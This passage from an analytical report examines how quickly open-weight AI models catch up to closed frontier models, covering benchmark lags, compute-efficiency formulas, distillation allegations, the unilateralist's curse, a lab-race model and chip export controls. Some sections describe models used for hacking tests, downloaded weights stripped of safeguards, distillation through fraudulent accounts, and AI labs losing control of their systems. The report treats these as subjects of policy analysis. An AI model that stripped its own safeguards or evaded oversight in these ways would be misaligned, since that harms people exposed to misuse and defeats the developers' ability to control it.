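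Sharing text and training settings seems to save less for large language models. Cottier's estimates for GPT-3-like models imply that these savings are small next to the cost of compute. His estimates leave out much of the skilled labour that good data and working software save, which may matter more to a university than to Google. Published weights, however, save the next builder the entire cost of pre-training. So the view is probably right about what volunteers add, but wrong about diffusion in general, because the most valuable downloads are usually weights that companies paid to train.

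Companies also gain from what the communities share. A closed laboratory can use a public dataset or test without publishing anything in return. Phang and colleagues worried that better-funded groups would take ideas from EleutherAI's open discussions and publish them without credit, but they accepted this risk as part of working in public. Tan and colleagues describe a newer problem, dependence on paid coding assistants. Many open-source developers now write software with tools such as Claude Code, and may be giving the companies that make them a detailed record of how they work, which could help train the companies' next models.

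Every group in this section needed a sponsor. Google and CoreWeave supplied EleutherAI's chips, the French state supplied BLOOM's, and Nvidia helps to equip Ai2. The groups differ in how much they rely on other people's models. If companies stopped publishing weights, Ai2 could keep training from scratch on its own data, though its models would be some way behind the frontier. Open-R1 and INTELLECT-3 could not have started without published weights.

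## How quickly do followers catch up, and at what cost?

By most measurements, the best open-weight models of 2026 were between three and eight months behind the best closed ones. Groups that build on published weights, as Cursor and Open-R1 did, have to wait about that long for a new capability.

### Measuring a lag

Researchers usually measure the lag by finding the first closed model that scored at least as high as the follower on some test, then comparing release dates. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) does this with the general index kept by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June 2026, a level OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. But the leader by then, Anthropic's Fable 5, scored 60, nine points higher than GLM-5.2.

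When a leader makes a sudden jump, the gap in points grows that day, but the lag in months grows only as time passes without anyone matching it.

Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many tests into one score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2025 it found that open models had trailed the best closed models by three months on average, or about seven points. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, put the average since January 2026 at four months and eight points. OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, released eight and a half months apart, also differ by eight points. The four-month lag looks shorter partly because closed models improve in jumps. When a new closed model far exceeds an open model's score, the lag in months depends on the date of the jump but not its size.

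The change from three months to four is too small to mean much. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6, which Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed five months earlier. But Epoch's margin of error for K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3. GPT-5 had passed the low end eight months before K2.6 was released, and GPT-5.5 Pro, released three days after it, only just reached the high end. This range overstates the uncertainty about the lag, since errors in the index probably affect similar models in similar ways, but a one-month change is still well within that uncertainty.

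### What different tests find

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how far leading open-weight models lag the frontier in hacking skills. It gave models 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, with five attempts at each. Eighteen of the tasks suited a technically minded beginner, and eight needed an expert with ten years' experience. AISI also tested the models on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

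CAISI, the American government's testing centre, has measured general ability as well as hacking. CAISI (2026) published its assessment of DeepSeek's V4 Pro in May. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists later results from Epoch AI, including one from a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

| Measurement | Follower | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general index, October 2025 | Best open models, on average | 3 months |
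| Epoch AI, general index, May 2026 | Best open models, on average | 4 months |
| CAISI, general ability, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| AISI, short hacking tasks, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, short hacking tasks, July 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5 months |
| AISI, simulated network attack, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, furniture assembly, September 2026 | Best open models | About 7 months |
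| Epoch AI, hacking index, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

AISI summarises its results as a lag of four to seven months. That slightly understates DeepSeek's lag, because V4 Pro did worse on the simulated attack than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that was not at the frontier even when it came out. AISI gives the simulated attacks less weight because it has fewer of them. It also thinks its testers slightly underestimated the open models, since they made no special effort to get the best performance from them.

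The longer lags may be more accurate for general ability too. *How far behind are open models*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, compares public tests with private ones, whose questions developers can't see in advance. The trend was much the same on both, but the public tests understated the gap by almost a factor of two. Developers can tune a model to a public test, and the test's questions may end up in training data. However, people who run private tests often use outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and some hosts run open models less accurately than the developer would. Part of the extra gap may therefore come from bad hosting.

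It's hard to say whether the lag is still shrinking. AISI's figure for hacking has fallen from the six to ten months it measured through most of 2025, while Epoch's general figure has risen slightly. Over a longer period, the lag has clearly shrunk. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that an open model took more than a year to match GPT-4, which came out in March 2023. By December 2025, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* put the gap at four to eight months, using other organisations' data.

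### Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro

Moonshot's Kimi K3, announced on 16 July 2026, seemed for a few days to have ended the lag. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), it beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote that the gap was now "something approaching a matter of weeks" (quoted in Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.*).

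A week after the launch, CAISI and AISI published a joint test of K3's hacking skills. On average, K3 reached step 17 of the simulated attack, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. In 41 tasks that involved attacking the software inside Google's Chrome browser, K3 never ran code of its own choosing, the most serious outcome, while the leading models did so in about 20.

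The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so these scores measure abilities that ordinary customers can't easily use. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks. A hacker who can use only public versions might get more help from K3 than from a stronger model that refuses.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, put the overall lag at four months or more, with six as his best guess. He thought the lag was fewer months than before, but that each month now brings more progress.

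Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro, an improved version of K3, on 23 October and published the weights on 4 November, as it had promised. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* calls it the company's most capable open-weight model of about three trillion weights. Moonshot trained K3 further with reinforcement learning across hundreds of fields, so it didn't have to pay for a new base model.

K3.1 Pro reportedly scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis index in October, against 58 for the leader, Claude Opus 5.5. It also outscored OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). Anthropic had released Opus 5.5 a month earlier, so if no closed model had reached 55 before then, the lag was about one month by the method described above.

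Moonshot's own results are much more uneven. The table gives some of the scores reproduced in ITHome's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*.

| Test | K3.1 Pro | Best closed model compared |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 75.5 | 74.2 (Opus 5.5) |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (work through typed commands) | 65.7 | 66.4 (Opus 5.5) |
| Terminal-Bench-Science (the same for scientific work) | 38.1 | 68.1 (Astra) |
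| Program Bench (programming) | 31.5 | 65.0 (Opus 5.5) |
| HLE-Diamond (very hard exam questions) | 39.4 | 65.8 (Astra) |
| ExploitBench (attacking browser software) | 74.7 | 100 (Astra) |

An average over such results can hide how much the lag varies by task. A company that wants a model to fix software might see no lag, while a laboratory that wants help with scientific work would find K3.1 Pro far behind.

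K3.1 Pro also does less well in everyday use than the index suggests. Agent Arena ranks models on real jobs that people give them, using signs such as praise, complaints, corrections and failed commands. After more than 17,500 sessions, K3.1 Pro was the best open model but only 13th overall.

By 4 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 11 to 12 points behind the best closed models on the Artificial Analysis index, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). The same article cites a different index on which it had matched an American model within 93 days. If both reports of the Artificial Analysis score are right, the gap in points roughly quadrupled in six weeks. New closed models or a new version of the index could explain that. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) gave the much weaker Kimi K2.6 a score of 54 in April,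 only one point below K3.1 Pro's score in October. That makes sense only if the scale had changed.

The hacking scores are the clearest example of a follower reaching a fixed level while the leader keeps improving. In July, K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench and the leading American models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Three months later, K3.1 Pro had almost reached 76%, but Astra had scored 100%. The comparison is rough because government testers ran the July tests, while Moonshot published the October scores.

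Moonshot removed cybersecurity material from the training data to limit misuse, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. The published model solves 81% of the problems on one of the company's internal hacking tests, while the unrestricted version solved 90.5%. Part of the remaining lag in hacking is therefore deliberate, and Moonshot or a competitor could choose differently next time.

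### Why old capabilities get cheaper and new ones dearer

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. If efficiency improves by a constant factor each year:

cost of matching a fixed level = original cost ÷ (yearly efficiency gain)^years

Meanwhile, leaders spend their savings and much more on larger training runs. The next table starts with a model that cost $100 million to train. It assumes that frontier compute grows fivefold a year, roughly the pace of recent years, and that the price per unit of compute stays the same.

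| | Now | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching the original model, efficiency up threefold a year | $100 million | $33 million | $11 million |
| Matching the original model, efficiency up sixfold a year | $100 million | $17 million | $2.8 million |
| Training a new frontier model | $100 million | $500 million | $2,500 million |

At the slower rate of improvement, training a frontier model after two years costs 225 times as much as matching the old model, and at the faster rate it costs 900 times as much. Cheaper chips would reduce every figure for later years by the same proportion, so these ratios would not change.

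Nobody knows the yearly gain precisely. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimates that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a gain of 2.8-fold a year. The margin of error, 5 to 14 months, corresponds to a yearly gain of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold, so sixfold is a little above the range. At the two ends of that range, matching the $100 million model after two years would cost $30 million or $3.6 million. Performance here means how well models predict text, so the estimate may not hold for skills that come mainly from post-training, such as coding.

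Developers' own claims are similar. Kimi K3 is about 2.5 times as efficient to train as the previous generation, according to the Beijing government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM*. The first Kimi K2 came out a year before K3, so training efficiency would have risen about 2.5-fold in a year, though this is Moonshot's figure for its own models.

### Who gains from better efficiency?

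Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown argue in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) that falling costs do not let small developers overtake large ones. They describe an access effect, where better efficiency lets more people reach any given capability, and a performance effect, where it lets everyone get more from the budget they already have. A developer with a huge budget can use the same improvement to reach capabilities that nobody has had before.

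Suppose one laboratory can spend $1 billion on a training run and another $10 million, and that some new capability would cost $2 billion today. If efficiency improves threefold a year, the cost falls to $1 billion in about eight months, and the large laboratory gets there first. It takes almost five years to fall to $10 million. The small laboratory arrives too, but about four years later. With constant budgets and equal access to new methods:

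lag in years = log(leader's budget ÷ follower's budget) ÷ log(yearly efficiency gain)

At sixfold a year, the lag shrinks from 4.2 years to 2.6. Faster progress helps the small laboratory catch up sooner but doesn't change who is first. Because large developers will usually discover dangerous capabilities first, Pilz, Heim and Brown argue that these developers should test for them and share what they find. They also argue that governments should use the time before those capabilities become widely available to prepare defences.

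The argument has limits. Being ahead is worth less when further improvement no longer matters, as when a translation is already as good as the reader needs. Leaders may also keep their best methods secret, which would lengthen the lag, although publishing a model's weights shortens it drastically.

The real lags are much shorter than the formula predicts. Epoch estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about one-eleventh of the compute that OpenAI used for GPT-5. If the compute required falls threefold to sixfold a year, K2.5 should have been 16 to 26 months behind. It came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148 on Epoch's index, against GPT-5's 150. Epoch calls its compute estimate for GPT-5 speculative, but it is more confident about another pair. DeepSeek-V3.2 came out nine months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet and outscored it with about an eighth of the compute. The formula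 predicts a lag of well over a year.

The compute estimates could be wrong. Chinese companies may also have been unusually good at saving compute, since export controls gave them a strong reason to be, and the tests may overstate how capable their models are. American laboratories also say that their Chinese rivals have been copying from them.

### The distillation allegations

In February 2026 Anthropic accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax of using its Claude models to train their own. According to Miraflow, Anthropic said Moonshot had used thousands of fraudulent accounts to produce millions of conversations. Companies routinely use this technique, called distillation, on their own models, but Anthropic complained that outsiders had broken its terms of service to do it.

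OpenAI had made a similar complaint about DeepSeek in January 2025. DeepSeek's researchers denied that R1 had learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models when *Nature* published their paper on R1 that September. They accepted that their base model had learned from web pages, some of which would have contained text generated by other companies' models. American developers have copied one another too, as xAI did with OpenAI's models.

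Even if every accusation is true, we would still not know how much the copying helped. If a company collected 10 million conversations of 5,000 tokens each, it would have 50 billion tokens, about 0.3% of the 15.5 trillion that Moonshot used to train Kimi K2. Distillation on this scale could not replace pre-training, but it could make a large difference in post-training.

K3's uneven results are consistent with distillation. Mowshowitz calls the model "somewhat distilled" and thinks its post-training is closer to the frontier than its pre-training. The Decoder suggests that distillation may also explain why K3 did so badly at hacking. The public versions of American models have safeguards against hacking requests, so a model trained on their answers wouldn't learn much about attacking browsers. But a company that had less compute, or that concentrated on coding because its customers pay for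 it, could produce the same pattern without copying anyone. To tell these explanations apart, outsiders would need to compare two versions of a model, one trained with the copied conversations and one without, and only the accused companies could make them.

Distillation helps explain how a follower can be so close to the leaders with so little compute. If it explains much of that closeness, the short lags depend on continued access to the leaders' models and are a poor guide to how a follower would do alone.

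### What the tests leave out

Lags in months are measured between public releases, so they leave out the time that models spend inside the laboratory, such as the year Gopher spent at DeepMind. Followers also have unreleased models, such as Moonshot's unrestricted version of K3.1 Pro, so release dates understate the real lag only if leaders hold their models back for longer than followers do. That seems likely for the most dangerous models, because leaders now give them to selected partners first, while followers gain attention by publishing quickly. AISI also warns that it can't tell from its measurements whether open models will repeat the large jump that GPT-5.5 and the restricted Mythos made.

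Tests also tend to show what a model can do on a good attempt, whereas a business needs it to work nearly every time. K3 completed the whole simulated network attack once in ten tries, while the two best closed models completed it six and seven times. Small differences in reliability at each step add up in long jobs. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish a ten-step job without an error about 90% of the time, compared with about 60% for a model that gets each step right 95% of the time.

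Some of the follower's improvements come with new faults. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that K3 correctly answered 46% of questions in a test of factual knowledge, up from 33% for K2.6. But its hallucination rate, a measure of how often a model makes up an answer when it doesn't know, rose from 39% to 51%. Moonshot says K3.1 Pro hallucinates 65% less than before, according to Metro Libre.

Kimi K3's tokens are cheap, but it uses so many at full effort that it costs almost as much to run as GPT-5.6 Sol. Artificial Analysis spent an average of $0.94 per task on K3 and $1.04 on GPT-5.6 Sol. K3.1 Pro costs a third less per token than K3 did. But it activates 104 billion weights for every token, more than three times as many as Kimi K2.5, so whoever runs it needs more computing power for each answer.

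The weights of K3.1 Pro take up 5.6 terabytes at full precision. A single copy would need 30 chips with 192 gigabytes of memory each, or eight if its owner compresses the weights to a quarter of their size. That is within reach of a university or a medium-sized company. Serving tens of millions of people takes many such copies, and a country without large data centres couldn't do it even if it had the weights. Some hosts evidently have the capacity to serve models at large scale, since People's Daily Online reports that Chinese models processed 119 trillion tokens in one week of November on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models.

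Smaller models eventually remove part of this obstacle. Epoch found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a good home computer matched the performance of frontier models within a year.

Misusing a model takes far less computing power than serving millions of customers. At listed prices, a full attempt at AISI's simulated attack costs about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with $85 for the Claude models they roughly matched. In October 2026, Epoch's researchers used GLM-5.3 to study security fixes for the Firefox browser that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. The model turned these fixes into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

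## Why does stopping one builder not stop the spread?

Zhipu has published the weights of GLM-5.3, so anyone with enough chips could repeat the attacks on Firefox that Epoch's researchers built, and Zhipu could not stop them. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a developer can do with a model on its own servers, such as watching for abuse, cutting off a user, updating the safeguards or withdrawing the model. The developer loses all these powers over a downloaded copy. Whoever holds the copy can remove its safeguards, compress it to run on cheaper machines and pass it on without the developer knowing. For this reason, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) calls such releases irreversible.

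If any developer publishes a model's weights, others can use them without building a model of their own. The same weights can serve a ministry that fears losing access to American models, a company that wants to spend less and a student who wants to see how a model works.

### One release is enough

Suppose that n developers can each build a model with some capability, and that each has a chance p of publishing its weights, whatever the others do. The chance that all of them hold back is (1 − p)^n, so:

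chance of at least one release = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each developer independently has a 10% chance of publishing, the chance that at least one does is about 65% with ten developers and 88% with twenty. Stopping one of the ten reduces it from 65% to 61%. Stopping six would still leave a 34% chance, and halving the chance for all ten would leave 40%. If the 10% is each developer's chance per year, ten developers reach 88% after two years, the same as twenty developers in one year.

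The formula is hardly needed for ordinary abilities, because companies like Moonshot publish routinely. It is more useful for a capability that most developers would prefer to withhold.

Publication is also only one way to get a capability. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) adds theft, leaks, distillation, access bought through a middleman and independent development. In its model, each route has a constant chance of succeeding in any short period, and the rates of independent routes add up. For example, if five independent routes would each take five years on average, the first success comes after one year on average. Blocking one route raises that average to 15 months.

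Withholding a model therefore mainly delays people who have few other ways to get its capabilities. This can hold back a defender with no alternative, such as a small hospital's security staff, longer than an attacker with several, such as a foreign intelligence agency. But an amateur criminal may have no alternative either, and Commey doesn't conclude that developers should always publish.

The first release of a capability matters most. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), an open model adds little risk if it only repeats what people can already get cheaply elsewhere. In August 2025, OpenAI tested its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b on troubleshooting and practical knowledge related to biological weapons. The model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, but open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well. By this reasoning,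 OpenAI's release added little risk in the areas tested.

The reasoning is sound once somebody has published, but a developer can also use it beforehand by arguing that someone else will publish soon anyway. If all ten developers think this way, p is much higher than 10%.

### Are the decisions independent?

The formula assumes that each developer decides separately. In practice, few companies can train such models, many of them need chips from the same suppliers, and Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu, MiniMax, Tencent and Xiaomi all answer to the Chinese government.

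Suppose a government has a 50% chance of allowing releases and, if it does, each developer under it has a 20% chance of publishing. Each developer still has a 10% chance of publishing overall, but the chance of at least one release changes considerably.

| Who decides whether releases are allowed | Nine developers | Ten developers | Twenty developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each developer for itself | 61% | 65% | 88% |
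| Two governments, with the developers split as evenly as possible | 53% | 56% | 69% |
| One government | 43% | 45% | 49% |

With one government in charge, the chance cannot exceed 50%, however many developers there are. Stopping a government's whole group of developers can achieve far more than stopping a single developer, which achieves little in any row.

China seems closer to the bottom row than it was a year ago. In July 2026 officials talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limiting foreign access to top AI models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). In October the commerce ministry proposed export controls that could cover Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max, as The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* reported. The draft exempts open-source technology that is already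 public, which nobody could withdraw. It also offers automatic licences for some open-source exports, so it may not stop many releases.

Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that by November, Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot had all released models with weaker hacking abilities. This is good evidence that the companies' decisions weren't independent, but it doesn't show that the government's proposed export ban caused them. The companies may have been reacting to the same danger, since the security company CrowdStrike had just reported that hackers used a DeepSeek model to attack organisations in 14 countries.

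Beijing has not settled on a policy for open-weight models. Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that President Xi Jinping listed both openness and "security and controllability" as priorities in a July speech. Thorbecke thinks, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, that the government is showing it could cut off the supply of these models, without yet doing so. Even if it did, Meta, Nvidia and Mistral could still publish theirs.

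### The unilateralist's curse

Even a careful, well-meaning developer can make a harmful release. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes several people who all want what is best for everyone. Each of them can take some step alone, such as publishing a dangerous discovery, and does so if they think it would do more good than harm. Their estimates contain random errors, so even if the step is harmful, someone may overrate it and go ahead. The chance of this follows the same formula, with p now the chance that one person wrongly judges the step to be beneficial.

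If the harm is as large as a typical error (one standard deviation), each person has a 16% chance of mistaking it for a benefit. The chance that at least one person acts is about 50% with four people and 82% with ten. The group as a whole may judge well, but its most optimistic member determines whether the action happens. One of the paper's examples is Thomas Austin, who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859, which many others could have done before him but hadn't.

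Bostrom and his co-authors propose that people in this position should hold back more than their own judgement suggests. They could vote, or ask themselves why everybody else had decided against acting. They could also defer to the law, but national laws only move the problem from builders to governments, because the government that views the step most favourably will allow it. If the United States forbade a release and China didn't, Moonshot could still publish.

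Coordination has sometimes worked. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The pause held until February 1975, when attendees at a conference at Asilomar agreed on guidelines. But it lasted only months, and a similar agreement on AI weights would have to hold for as long as the capability remained dangerous.

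The curse applies only if publishing really is harmful. If it's beneficial, having many developers who can act alone is an advantage, because a few overcautious ones can't prevent it. EleutherAI's volunteers thought that releasing large models would help safety research, and the theory of the curse can't establish whether they were right. Bostrom and colleagues concede that much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks whose contemporaries would have outvoted them.

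Two of the model's assumptions fit AI companies badly. Companies' errors may not be independent, since they read the same research and run similar tests, and if they all miss the same danger, adding more companies adds little to the risk. The people in the model also care only about the common good, while companies have commercial reasons to publish. A company that expects to gain customers may publish even when it estimates that doing so will cause slightly more harm than good, so the chance of a harmful release could be higher than in the model.

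### How the motives combine

Groups can help one another build a model even if they want it for different reasons. Rakuten AI 3.0, launched in March 2026 as Japan's largest model, received money from Geniac, the Japanese government's AI programme. Its configuration files showed that Rakuten had built it on DeepSeek V3, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*. Japanese taxpayers had helped pay to adapt a model that a Chinese company had paid to pre-train for its own reasons.

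States, companies and open communities support each other's work on AI. States subsidise chips and developers, and companies such as Airbnb use the resulting models. Investors see this demand and fund the next models. Researchers and volunteers improve the shared software for training and testing, which lowers everyone's costs. If one group withdraws, another may take over its role, as the French state did when it supplied the computing for BLOOM.

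But these motives also conflict. A good free model weakens the case for training another one. Singapore's main national model, Sea-Lion, is built on Alibaba's Qwen, as is a second model with Geniac funding, from the Japanese laboratory Abeja. Their builders get a capable model sooner and for less money, but they don't become developers who could replace Alibaba. Free models also limit what other developers can charge, which makes investors less willing to fund new models.

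Free models therefore help a capability spread quickly now, but may leave fewer developers able to produce the next one, which would lower n in the formula. A country that relies on Qwen saves a great deal of money but depends on decisions made at Alibaba and in Beijing.

If Beijing did stop the releases, governments would again have a reason to pay for their own training. According to Stanford FSI, the American order of June 2026 strengthened the case for sovereign AI in this way. Governments could start from the last weights China had published, but most would need years to build up the chips and staff, so the interruption could be long.

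### Could sharing everything slow the race?

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model in which the leading laboratories slow down when they are completely open with one another. Three laboratories race from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each chooses what share of its compute to use for making models more capable, while a fixed 5% goes to safety research and the rest to customers. The earlier a laboratory finishes, the better its odds of winning a commercial prize, but if any of them loses control of its AI, all three lose everything.

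In the main scenario, going slower is safer because safety researchers have more time to learn. A laboratory accepts another month of delay only if:

danger removed by the delay ≥ N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

Here N is the number of laboratories, r is the monthly cost of waiting (0.25%), κ is the strength of the contest (7.5% a month), and π is the prize's share of the industry's final value (one half). The right-hand side is about 8.3% a month. If a common rule slowed all three laboratories equally, none would fall behind, so the rule would be worth accepting at just 0.25%.

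| Arrangement | Compute spent on making models more capable | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| All three race | 50% | 75% |
| One slows down alone | 0.06% for that laboratory, 35% for the others | 57% |
| A common rule binds all three | 0.06% | 6% |
| All publish every finding at once | 0.06% on average | 6% |

A common rule for all three laboratories lengthens the process from 18 months to 69. If only one laboratory holds back, the effect is just 27% as large, because the other two slow down only partly.

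Publishing everything works as well as the rule because it removes two private reasons for speed. First, a laboratory can't get ahead if its competitors receive each discovery immediately. Second, a racing laboratory counts only a third of the danger from its own speed. When it publishes everything, its research moves all three laboratories forward together, so the danger it adds and the time it saves grow in the same proportion, and it has to weigh the whole danger against the gain.

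The numbers are illustrative. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the contest so that racing laboratories would spend half their compute on research. If the chance of catastrophe in a race is 25% instead, the common rule still reduces it to about 4%, but less of the difference is due to the contest.

The model leaves out foreign competitors, the money laboratories earn along the way, the benefits to customers and the losses of everyone outside the industry. Catastrophe in the model means losing control of AI, so it doesn't cover harm done by people who use the published findings, and complete openness would help those people most.

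Today's open-weight releases also differ greatly from what Gan describes. Followers publish their models while the leaders keep theirs private, so the leaders give up little of their advantage and can study the followers' work for free. Weights also don't reveal everything a developer learned while making them. Gan's result is a reason to take sharing among leaders seriously, but it doesn't show that Moonshot's releases slow anyone down.

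### The case against inevitability

The argument so far assumes that followers can keep reproducing the leaders' work. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers about systems that could do AI research. Three of them doubted that laboratories could keep such advances to themselves, because staff change jobs, spies steal secrets and other researchers make the same discoveries.

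Of the 20 respondents who gave a clear answer, ten thought that companies would keep these models for internal use and only four expected a public release. Twelve of all 25 respondents mentioned protecting a competitive advantage as a reason for keeping the models internal, and ten mentioned scarce compute, which a company might use more profitably for its own research than for serving customers.

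The study is useful for identifying arguments, but not for estimating how common each opinion is. Only 25 of the 182 researchers invited took part in the interviews, which were held in August and September 2025, and the sample wasn't random. Three participants raised this doubt, but the other 22 didn't necessarily disagree with them.

The strongest case against inevitable spread combines this secrecy with rising costs and the shortage of chips. The estimate of a four-year lag for a follower with a hundredth of the leader's budget assumed that the follower learned the leader's methods and so became three times as efficient each year. If secrecy meant it became only 1.5 times as efficient each year, the lag would be more than eleven years. Leaders' budgets are also growing quickly, so a follower that can't match that growth falls further behind.

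Money may not be enough for a follower to catch up, because only a few companies make the best chips and governments can restrict their sale. A leader could also use its best model to design the next one, and keep that best model private so that followers couldn't distil it. Six of the interviewed researchers worried about power becoming concentrated in this way, and one thought that the first to automate AI research might control the field permanently. Many national AI projects lack clear funding and technical expertise, as Stanford FSI notes, so a country may fail to catch up even if it badly wants to.

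On this view, followers might never catch up, but they would eventually reach today's level if they could buy enough chips. Even so, delaying the spread of a dangerous capability by eleven years would be very valuable.

The lags measured in 2026 were a few months long, which weakens this case. They don't refute it, because the lags were short partly because followers had access to other developers' models, and followers could lose that access.

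A better objection is that secrecy is expensive. Ten of the interviewed researchers mentioned financial pressure to release models. One, a start-up founder, said that laboratories "need to raise another $20 billion every year" and must show investors growing revenue. A laboratory could try to earn that revenue from weaker models while withholding its best one. Anthropic did something similar when it withheld Mythos from the public in April 2026, but two months later it was selling Fable 5, which has the same underlying model as Mythos 5.

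## What has slowed the spread or reduced the wish to rebuild?

Zhipu planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026, but late in the month it still hadn't appeared. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a person familiar with the project blamed the delay partly on American companies' growing success in blocking distillation, and expected new American chip rules to push the release into 2027. Both measures make models harder to build. Governments could also reduce the wish to build them, for example by guaranteeing their allies access to American models, but they have done much less of this.

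### Chip controls

Since October 2022 the United States has tried to slow China's developers by restricting exports of the most advanced AI chips. Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* recounts how the rules have changed since then, and each version left a gap.

| Date | American rule | What Chinese companies could still do |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricted the most advanced chips | Buy Nvidia's A800 and H800, designed to fall just below the limits |
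| October 2023 | Tightened the limits | Buy the weaker H20, until April 2025 |
| January 2025 | Required licences worldwide, but Washington never enforced this | Rent chips in other countries |
| January 2026 | Allowed case-by-case licences for the H200, a strong but not top-of-the-line chip | Apply for a licence |
| November 2026 | Required licences for large-scale rental to Chinese companies abroad | Rent small amounts, smuggle chips or use Chinese ones |

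The early gaps in export controls were large. Chinese customers bought about 237,500 Nvidia A800 and H800 chips in a year, according to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*. The Commerce Department's January 2026 rule change (BIS, 2026) has mattered less so far. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the department had approved nearly 880,000 chips for Chinese buyers by May, but none had shipped. Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China.

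Smugglers have supplied many more chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 they had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100s, about a third of China's computing power. The range, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, is wide because much smuggling goes undetected. Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI* cites an estimate for 2026 by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that smuggled chips provide 22% of China's AI compute and chips rented abroad another 24%. Enforcement has been thin, with only eight American export-control officers working abroad in 2025. Prosecutors allege that when one of them went to check a company's servers in a Southeast Asian warehouse, he saw dummies carrying stickers peeled from the real machines.

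The latest rule, in force since 19 November, covers rented computing power. A data centre anywhere in the world needs a licence to give Chinese companies more than about 750 H100s provide, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Linked data centres count as one. A Chinese company could still rent smaller amounts from several unconnected operators, but it would struggle to combine them for a large training run. Operators that already serve such customers have until 17 February 2027 to get permission, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

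How long could this delay Chinese models? The reasoning that links a follower's budget to its lag gives a rough answer:

extra delay in years = log(1 ÷ share of compute left) ÷ log(yearly efficiency gain)

| Compute lost, with no replacement | Delay if efficiency rises threefold a year | Delay if it rises sixfold |
|---|---|---|
| 24% (everything China rents abroad) | 3 months | 2 months |
| 46% (rented and smuggled chips) | 7 months | 4 months |
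| 75% (a single developer that rents mostly abroad; illustrative) | 15 months | 9 months |

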